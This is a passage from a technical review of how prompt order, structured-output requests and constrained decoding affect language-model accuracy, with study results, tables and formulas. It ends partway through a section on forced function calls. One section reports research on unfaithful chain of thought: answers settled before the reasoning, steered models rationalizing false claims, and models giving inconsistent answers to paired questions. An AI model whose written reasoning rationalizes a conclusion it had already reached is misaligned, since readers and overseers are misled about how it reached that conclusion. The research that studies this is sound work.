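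Prompts can also lead a model to answer before reasoning when nobody intended it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model was right in all 100 trials with a 10-line prompt that told it to go through the situation, task, action and result. When a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching app included the same instruction, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

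Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to open with its conclusion. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then reasoned its way to driving. But the long prompt also asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words and had the model speak as a job candidate. In the condition with no correct answers, no response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so answering too early doesn't fully explain those failures. The study also used a single question, so it is more useful as a reason to test the full production prompt than as a measurement of the effect of order.

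### Verdicts and critiques from model judges

Developers often have one model grade another's responses, commonly asking it to write a critique before its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this format with giving the verdict first and with giving only a verdict. The judge models decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion on a list. Their verdicts then served as rewards for training two small models.

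Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best trained model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. Nearly all of the advantage came from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, for which this order was best or tied in all eight comparisons, compared with four of eight for the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it, which would be the same problem as in the driving model.

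They also compared the verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings. They were better than critique-first judges at recognizing responses that met a criterion but worse at rejecting those that didn't. A developer who mainly wants to catch bad responses may therefore prefer the critique first, but should measure the two kinds of error separately either way.

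In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when it came after the verdict. This is weak evidence for putting the verdict first, because a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to match.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it produces the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. They used five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers. For each layer, they took the average activations for examples that ended in "yes" and subtracted the average for those that ended in "no":

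$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

They then scored new examples by how closely their activations pointed in the direction $\mathbf{w}$. The table shows the results for the two largest models. AUC is the probability that an example ending in "yes" gets a higher score than one ending in "no", so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
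|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | Gemma 2 9B | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | Gemma 2 9B | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | Gemma 2 9B | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
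| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the models seem to work out more of the answer as they write. Asking for reasoning can help even when the probe can predict the answer beforehand. On anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen's final answers almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, yet asking for reasoning raised its accuracy by 12 points. The solved examples in the prompt contained reasoning in only one of the two conditions, which may have changed the model's early answer.

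To test whether the direction $\mathbf{w}$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often flipped the answer, more often than equally large changes in random directions did. The written reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so changed its answer about a sentence from implausible to plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the final answer didn't follow from it.

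The researchers also changed the activations at the answer itself, so some flips may have come from that change and not from an earlier decision. Their method had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

An early answer isn't always final either. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with faulty reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So a model that doesn't need written reasoning to reach an answer can still change that answer when the reasoning it is given supports a different one.

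#### Rationalization on ordinary questions

Models also justify answers they were already inclined to give even when no one has altered their activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, plus one pretrained model, on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes".

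When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In the printed example, its reasoning correctly places the two in different hemispheres. With the places reversed, the correct answer was yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In one of these, its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

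Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as rationalization only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini rationalized on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

Changing the wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce the same pattern without any rationalization. Probes detected some of the bias towards yes or no before the reasoning began, which is evidence for rationalization but doesn't prove it. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they cover only simple comparisons and one kind of inconsistency. A sensible-looking argument may have been fitted to the conclusion, so each fact and step needs to be checked separately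 when the reasoning is used to verify an answer.

### When the answer can come first

Answering first does little or no harm to performance when the model can get the answer in one pass. In these experiments, that was true of judging social behaviour, answering easy questions about pictures and choosing a driving command with a well-trained model. Answering first is a poor choice for word problems, formulas and logical deductions, where the answer depends on results that the model hasn't written yet.

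A simple way to decide whether the answer can come first is to run the same few hundred questions without reasoning and with reasoning first. Accuracy without reasoning is a good first estimate of accuracy in an answer-first format. If the two scores are close, both on average and on the difficult questions, the answer can come first, and the program can stop the model there unless someone needs the explanation. The difficulty of a task for people isn't a reliable guide to this choice, and neither is a probe.

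If the model does better when it reasons first, readers can still see the answer at the top. The model can write its reasoning and then its answer, and the program can swap them before displaying the result. Readers then have to wait for the model to finish reasoning before they see the answer.

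## Asking for JSON, XML or another structure

To move an answer to the top, a program must first find it in the model's output, so developers often ask for structured output such as JSON. For a question about wages, the output might be `{"reasoning": "40 hours at $10 is $400, and 5 hours at $12 is $60.", "answer": 460}`. A schema describes the required fields.

A prompt can only request a structure. To enforce it, a developer needs constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema. Many studies have tested the request and constrained decoding together, so it is hard to tell what effect the request has on its own.

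The usual measure of the damage is the format tax:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{accuracy in free text} - \text{accuracy under the required format}.$$

If a model solves 90% of a set of problems in free text and 84% in JSON, the tax is 6 points. A negative tax means the structure helped.

### The first measurements and the objections to them

Tam, Wu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) by testing several models that are now long out of date. On GSM8K, they compared free-text answers with answers to two kinds of JSON request, one that named the fields and one that didn't.

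| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Not all of these losses are failures of reasoning. Tam and colleagues' parser failed on 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses to GSM8K, which probably explains most of that model's large drop in accuracy. In OpenAI's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

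In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, objected to the prompts that Tam and colleagues used. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, naming the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt also found that scores depended heavily on how answers were extracted. The same free-text responses from Llama 3 8B scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. With better prompts, enforced JSON beat unenforced output on all three reasoning tasks, by 1 to 4 points.

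However, Kurt's unenforced prompts also asked for JSON on two of the three tasks, so they couldn't show how much the request itself lowers scores. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, replaced them with free-text prompts. Llama 3 8B still did about as well in JSON, but GPT-4o-mini did worse at tracking shuffled objects, scoring 95.1% in free text and between 79.7% and 89.8% in JSON, depending on which of OpenAI's structured-output features Castillo used. On the other two tasks, its scores were within three points of each other. The early dispute left open how common the losses are with fair prompts and how much of them comes from the request.

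### Ten models and four formats

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested format requests with and without enforcement. They asked six open-weight models and four API-only models for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Three of the four tasks had definite answers: competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth was open-ended writing.

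The schemas for problems with definite answers had only two fields, with the reasoning before the answer, so an answer-first layout can't explain the losses. Models could write up to 8,192 tokens, and Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the markup was broken. The table shows how average accuracy changed when the prompt requested a structure but nothing enforced it, with the models' hidden reasoning switched off.

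| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change with a requested structure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 |

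Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons between structured output and free text on open models, covering every combination of model, task and format, with and without enforcement. Accuracy was significantly worse with structured output in 72 comparisons and significantly better in four, and no format was consistently the worst. Losses were most common in mathematics, with 40 in 48 comparisons, against 26 for the logic puzzles and six for the science questions. However, the science test has only 198 questions, so it could easily miss a loss of a few points.

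When five models had to write in LaTeX, their quality scores from a judge model also fell, by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores changed little when the judge read only the prose, without the markup, so the writing itself had become worse.

#### How much comes from the request

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched constrained decoding on or off for 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Structure significantly affected accuracy in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the prompt alone. On average, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

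Most of the accuracy loss remained even when the instructions described the grammar, gave two examples, or did both. Models also lost accuracy when they followed the format. Enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed 4 to 6 points below free text.

The three newer API models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a structure, although GPT-5.4-nano did very badly with enforced XML. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this resilience comes from training on structured output, other training or scale, because the developers don't publish those details. All three are small or fast models, so the resilience doesn't seem to require a very large model.

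### Shorter responses and flipped answers

A request for structure can change how much a model writes before it answers. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, one in free text and one structured. The structured response was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens.

Without enforcement, models gave wrong structured answers to 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. These errors were least common when the two responses were about the same length. Their rate rose above 40% when the structured response was far shorter or longer.

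Writing fewer steps could well cause errors, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because a model that handles a question poorly may also stop early or write too much. The models also sampled their tokens at random, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt in free text.

### When structure helps

The four significant gains, and some smaller ones, had several causes. SmolLM3 scored 22.9% on the four-choice science questions in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost any change that made it pick an answer could help. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-text responses to the logic puzzles. A reasoning field prevented this, and most of the model's gains disappeared when Lee and colleagues left those guesses out.

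In free text, Nemotron often began a logic puzzle by drawing a table and filling it in before working through the clues, and its early mistakes then spread. The JSON format improved on this default order by making the model reason in sequence first.

With structured output, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on the logic puzzles, by about 4 to 13 points in most formats. Lee and colleagues read 100 examples from each model and found that most of the free-text failures were reasoning errors, not problems extracting the answer. The gains didn't carry over to mathematics or science.

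### Solving first and formatting afterwards

The most direct remedy is to use two calls. In the first, the model solves the problem in free text, with no mention of a format. In the second, it rewrites its solution in the required structure. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this was significantly better than writing the structured answer in one pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. For example, Qwen3-32B scored 6 to 7 points below free text on each task with one pass, but 1 to 2 points above it with two.

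The second pass needs checking too. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar but no examples, its reformatted answers to the logic puzzles scored 36.3 points below free text. With examples and no grammar, they scored 4.5 points above free text. A second pass also roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes users wait longer.

The format of the final answer matters little once the reasoning is done. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compared plain-text and JSON answers that six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models wrote from the same free-text reasoning. On the last-letter task, JSON scored 2.7 to 6.6 points higher when it was requested but not enforced, although several of these differences were within the margin of error.

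Models that can reason in a hidden scratchpad, often called thinking, can do the two jobs separately within one call. Turning thinking on significantly improved scores in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Eight of the 11 losses were on the logic puzzles. Thinking didn't undo the damage to writing, and for some models it made it worse.

The scratchpad seems to work because the output format barely affects it. On the same question, the model thought for about as long before structured output as before free text, and at most 3% of the sentences in its thinking mentioned the format. So the model has already worked out most of the answer when it starts to fill in the fields.

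A model without a scratchpad can also reason in visible text first and then write the structure in the same response. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) automates this by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which turns on constrained decoding. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) recommends the same order for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Long schemas and hard problems

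*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the tax depends on a model's spare capacity. Fan gave four models 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, with a much more demanding schema than Lee and colleagues used. The model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known values, plan every operation, fill in seven fields for each step and propose another way to check the result.

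A fair comparison also has to account for this extra work, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for nearly all the same content in ordinary prose under headings.

| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

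The extra content lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and putting that content in JSON lowered the score by another 28. XML produced similar losses. On the much easier GSM8K problems, the same kind of JSON prompt changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

#### Running out of tokens

Haiku's losses came mostly from a token limit. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per response, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit, usually without a correct answer. Sonnet reached it only 5% of the time, partly because its solutions are much shorter. On problems both models got right in free text, the median solution was 94 tokens for Sonnet and 665 for Haiku.

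When Fan raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, Haiku's score in JSON rose to 81.7%. At 8,192 tokens it reached 84.0%, higher than its original score in detailed prose. So most of the 28-point gap between prose and JSON came from the length of the JSON responses. The remaining gap to free text was 4.7 points.

GPT-4o-mini's responses, by contrast, never reached the limit, and raising it to 8,192 tokens only moved the model's score from 34% to 36%. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields takes up some of the limited capacity the model needs for the mathematics. The results fit this explanation, but they come only from the models' outputs, so they can't show what happens inside the models.

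#### Shorter schemas

Fan also varied the schema. The answer-only version had a single field. The short version had fields for reasoning and an answer, and the medium version replaced the reasoning field with an approach and a list of steps.

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
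| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With the short schema, no model lost more than a point. GPT-4o's score collapsed with the answer-only schema, which shows how much it relied on written reasoning. The other models did much better with that schema, perhaps because they reasoned in text despite being told to write only JSON.

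The result for Sonnet is uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model. But if that change lowered only the long-schema scores, then the long schema did make the model users were getting at that point perform much worse.

#### Delaying the structure

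Fan also tested a prompt that told the model to think in natural language, then write JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it filled in the long schema as it reasoned. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its free-text score of 59.6%.

These gains overstate the benefit of waiting, because the delayed prompt also used a much smaller schema, similar in outline to the medium one. Haiku had scored 86.0% with the medium schema without a delay, so the shorter schema could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini had scored 47.1% with that schema, so the delay may have added about 10 points. Lee and colleagues' second pass is better evidence for formatting afterwards because they compared it with one-pass answers in the same formats.

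#### A stronger model

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The model missed ten problems only in JSON and three only in free text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). On GPQA, the JSON score was 4.0 points lower, which was also not a significant difference. Pooling the two tests makes the difference significant, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and adding a third, much harder test makes it non-significant again.

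With extended thinking on, Opus scored 94.7% on the AIME problems when answering in JSON. These results suggest that strong models may still lose a little accuracy when asked for structured output, but the results are weak evidence against Lee and colleagues' finding that newer closed models mostly avoid this loss.

### Why the studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other most sharply on Haiku 4.5. Asking it for JSON on mathematics problems slightly raised its score in one study and lowered it by 36 points in the other.

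| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, all at the hardest level |
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | Seven sections with many subfields |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Requested JSON | 92.9% | 52.5% |

Fan's other experiments largely resolve the conflict. Shortening the schema or raising the token limit was enough to remove most of the loss on the hard problems. Haiku scored 90.3% with the short schema, and 84.0% with the long schema and 8,192 tokens. Difficulty matters because harder problems need longer solutions, which leave less room for the extra fields. On the easier GSM8K problems, Haiku scored 96.0% both in free text and with a long schema.

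This doesn't explain the losses of the open models, which had short schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Some models evidently reason worse even in a simple structure, while others do so only when the schema is long or the token limit is low.

### Studies that found little effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of structured output on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They asked for answers to the same questions in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, repeated this with differently worded system prompts, and checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

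The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each tested at two significance levels. At the 5% level, structure changed accuracy significantly in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised it on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests.

The study could have missed a real effect. On questions about IT operations, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON, but even this gap was not significant. The study also used a short schema with a reasoning field, and several of the tasks were easy for GPT-4o, so the results are more reassuring for similar tasks and schemas than for hard problems or long schemas. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient, while smaller models showed an effect in seven of 24 scenarios.

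Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that requesting JSON improved some models' accuracy on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B rose from 90.9% to 95.1% and gpt-oss-20b from 73.8% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.9% to 80.5%. Enforcing JSON gave lower accuracy than requesting it for all three models, though Qwen3-8B's loss was small. Qwen3-8B had lost accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used harder problems.

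In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text. The model's thinking mode was on, and its reasoning used up the token limit before it reached an answer. As with Haiku, the limit caused most of the apparent format effect.

A more elaborate schema can also work if it leaves room to reason. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used a schema for logic problems in which every goal, derivation and verdict began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy with this schema was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

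*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a short request for JSON, XML or another format to prompts with many possible one-word answers made the answers less varied. Accuracy tests can't detect this effect, so anyone who uses a model to brainstorm or to generate test data should check for it separately.

### Newer models and clearer schemas

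There is less evidence on models from later in 2026. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether to act, ask a question or propose changing a constraint. For example, if a group choosing an apartment hasn't settled one preference, but the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking.

Li and colleagues compared their original prompt with one that spelled out what the JSON had to contain. They tested the models on pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair called for a question or a change. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs with the original prompt and 98.3% with the explicit one. The other two models also improved overall. Astra's responses were all readable JSON under both prompts, so better syntax can't explain its gain.

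The study shows that vague field descriptions can hurt much stronger models than those in the earlier tests, though it can't measure a format tax because it has no free-text condition. In another part of the study, Astra recognized all 720 cases that called for a changed constraint but never filled in the required action field. The original prompt hadn't consistently explained where the action should go.

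Small deviations from the format the parser expects can be just as damaging. In a two-step test, Gemini 3.1 Pro put its JSON inside a Markdown code block in 501 of 540 first responses, and the parser rejected all 501. Removing the code-block markers before parsing would avoid that failure without changing the prompt.

### When to ask for structure at once

Asking for structured output from the start is a reasonable default for classification, fact extraction and problems the model nearly always solves in free text. The schema should be short, define exactly what belongs in each field, and put a reasoning field before the answer if the task needs one. This approach usually works for harder problems too if the model is a recent closed one or has thinking switched on.

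Formatting afterwards is the better choice in three situations:

- An open-weight model has to solve problems with several steps and has no thinking mode.
- The output is a long piece of writing.
- A hard problem needs a long schema, and none of its fields can go.

Fan proposes delaying the structure when a weaker model faces a hard task, but free-text accuracy doesn't reliably show which model is weaker. Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same until they had to use the long schema. It is safer to run a few hundred typical questions in both free text and the exact schema, and to record accuracy, response lengths and the share of responses that hit the token limit.

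If many responses hit the limit, the developer should first raise it or cut fields. If the structured responses are much shorter and less accurate, the model is probably skipping steps, and adding a reasoning field may be enough to restore them. If accuracy is still low, a second pass is worth the extra computation. The prompt should include an example of the finished format, and the developer should check that the final answer hasn't changed.

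## Enforcing a structure during decoding

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output, as long as the model finishes before it reaches its token limit. Suppose a schema requires an object with one field, `answer`, that holds a whole number. The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token on its list, as usual.
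2. The software checks which tokens could still lead to a valid output. At the start, only tokens that begin with an opening brace qualify. After `{"answer":`, only a number can follow.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the output.

If $p$ is the model's own distribution and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, the masked distribution is

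$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is permitted}]}{\alpha(x_{<t})},$$

where $\alpha(x_{<t})$ is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass.

### How masking distorts the output

A developer would usually want the model's own distribution, limited to valid outputs:

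$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)\;\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{P(\text{valid})}.$$

Masking instead samples a valid output $x$ with probability $q(x) = p(x) / \prod_t \alpha(x_{<t})$. The correct distribution divides $p(x)$ by the same number for every valid output, while masking divides it by the product of that output's own feasible masses. Masking therefore favours outputs that begin with likely tokens and then reach a part of the grammar where the model would rarely have stayed valid without the mask.

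Suppose a model starts with token *a* 90% of the time and with *b* 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after *a* are valid, but all of those after *b* are.

| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Valid outputs, as a share of all outputs | Correct probability | Probability under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| *b* | 10% | 100% | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

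Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the software blocks neither, and the model still starts with *a* 90% of the time. Something similar can happen when a field accepts only certain values. If the permitted values are "Northern Ireland" and "Scotland" and the model would otherwise write "Norway", it may start with "Nor", which the grammar allows. The grammar then forces it to complete "Northern Ireland", even if "Scotland" was the more likely of the two permitted answers.

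*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings: 00000, and every five-digit string of 0s and 1s that starts with 1. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, each valid one should appear one time in 17. With masking, 00000 appears half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only more 0s.

### Sampling from the correct distribution

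To correct the first token, the software would need to know how often each start leads to a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this quantity, called expected future grammaticality. If $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given start, produces a valid output, the correct next-token distribution is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid}) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{c(x_{\le t})}{c(x_{<t})}.$$

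In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after *a*, 1 after *b* and 0.109 at the start, so the probability of *a* is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8.3%. For a real grammar, calculating $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number can grow exponentially with length.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes whole outputs freely and the software discards the invalid ones. In the example, this would take about nine attempts per valid output. But if a model produces valid JSON 98% of the time, retrying the failures takes very little extra computation and causes no distortion.

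Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to reach the correct distribution with fewer wasted attempts. One method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), initially assumes that every permitted start will lead to a valid output. After each sample, it subtracts the probability of the invalid continuations it has found from its estimates. In the example, once it has tried *a*, it lowers its estimate of $c$ for *a* from 1 to 0.01, and later samples start with *a* only 8.3% of the time.

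ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many errors, it has to find each one separately and can become about as slow as rejection sampling, according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024). *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two alternatives that also converge on the correct distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial outputs in parallel, which suits graphics processors but takes more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly keeps the start of a complete output and rewrites the rest, and it can converge quickly on structured tasks.

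Training can also make a model's likely outputs fit the grammar better. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this using reinforcement learning without example answers. A frozen reference model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and how likely the input is given the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the training improved constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points when decoding always took the most probable permitted token. On two of the tasks, this did at least as well as sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

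Even exact sampling can't undo every effect of a forced structure. If all valid outputs begin with `{"answer":`, this prefix scales their probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't make one answer more likely than another, but it does force the model to answer immediately. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 using a schema with only an answer field. It wrote 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of 14.

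### Grammars that leave no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that some grammars limit what a model can solve. The proof applies to models that have a fixed number of layers, use numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length, and choose tokens deterministically. It also requires that the grammar permit only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no".

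If the constraint allows only a finite set of outputs, the longest one limits how many tokens the model can write, however long the input is. The model can therefore solve only problems in TC0, like a transformer that answers immediately. TC0 is believed to exclude the problem of deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one given node to another.

The limit no longer applies if the grammar permits reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for any procedure that takes a polynomial number of steps, some transformer can write out the steps and then answer in the original format.

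The theorem doesn't cover grammars with infinitely many valid outputs, a case Banerjee and colleagues leave open. It therefore doesn't apply to a schema with a text field of unlimited length, even if the model only ever writes a number in that field.

#### Switching the constraint on and off

Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, applies the grammar only inside double angle brackets, where the prompt tells the model to put expressions. The model writes freely until it opens the brackets and again after it closes them.

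They tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables instead of names and numbers. Each answer is an expression, such as the cost of hiring a vehicle in terms of the hours and the rate. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Free output, no reasoning | Constrained | Free output with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
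| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The constraint itself did little harm. For eight of the nine models, constrained output was at least as accurate as free output without reasoning. Constrained models wrote only a short expression, which is why they did worse than models that reasoned. CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points, and some of that gain came from fixing syntax. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the share of valid expressions rose from 82% to 94%.

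### How field order can force the answer first

The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so developers can easily overlook it when they write a schema. If the decoding software follows the schema's order, the model writes the first listed field first.

This schema asks for reasoning but makes the model answer first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "integer"},
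    "reasoning": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["answer", "reasoning"]
}
```

For the question about wages in the previous section, the model has to write 460 before it has written 400 or 60. Swapping the two fields corrects this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]
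}
```

The field order can also change between the developer's code and the model. A program that sorts field names alphabetically will put `answer` before `reasoning`. Renaming the reasoning field `analysis` avoids this, because it sorts before `answer`. It is still worth checking the order in the raw output, before any other program parses it.

### Two severe failures

#### Forced function calls

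In a function call, the model names a program and supplies its inputs, usually as JSON. A developer can force the model to make a call or let it decide whether to make one. Fan compared forced calls with other formats for GPT-4o-mini, using the same 100 hard MATH problems as the schema tests.

| Format | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode (valid JSON, no schema) | 51% | 436 |
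| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

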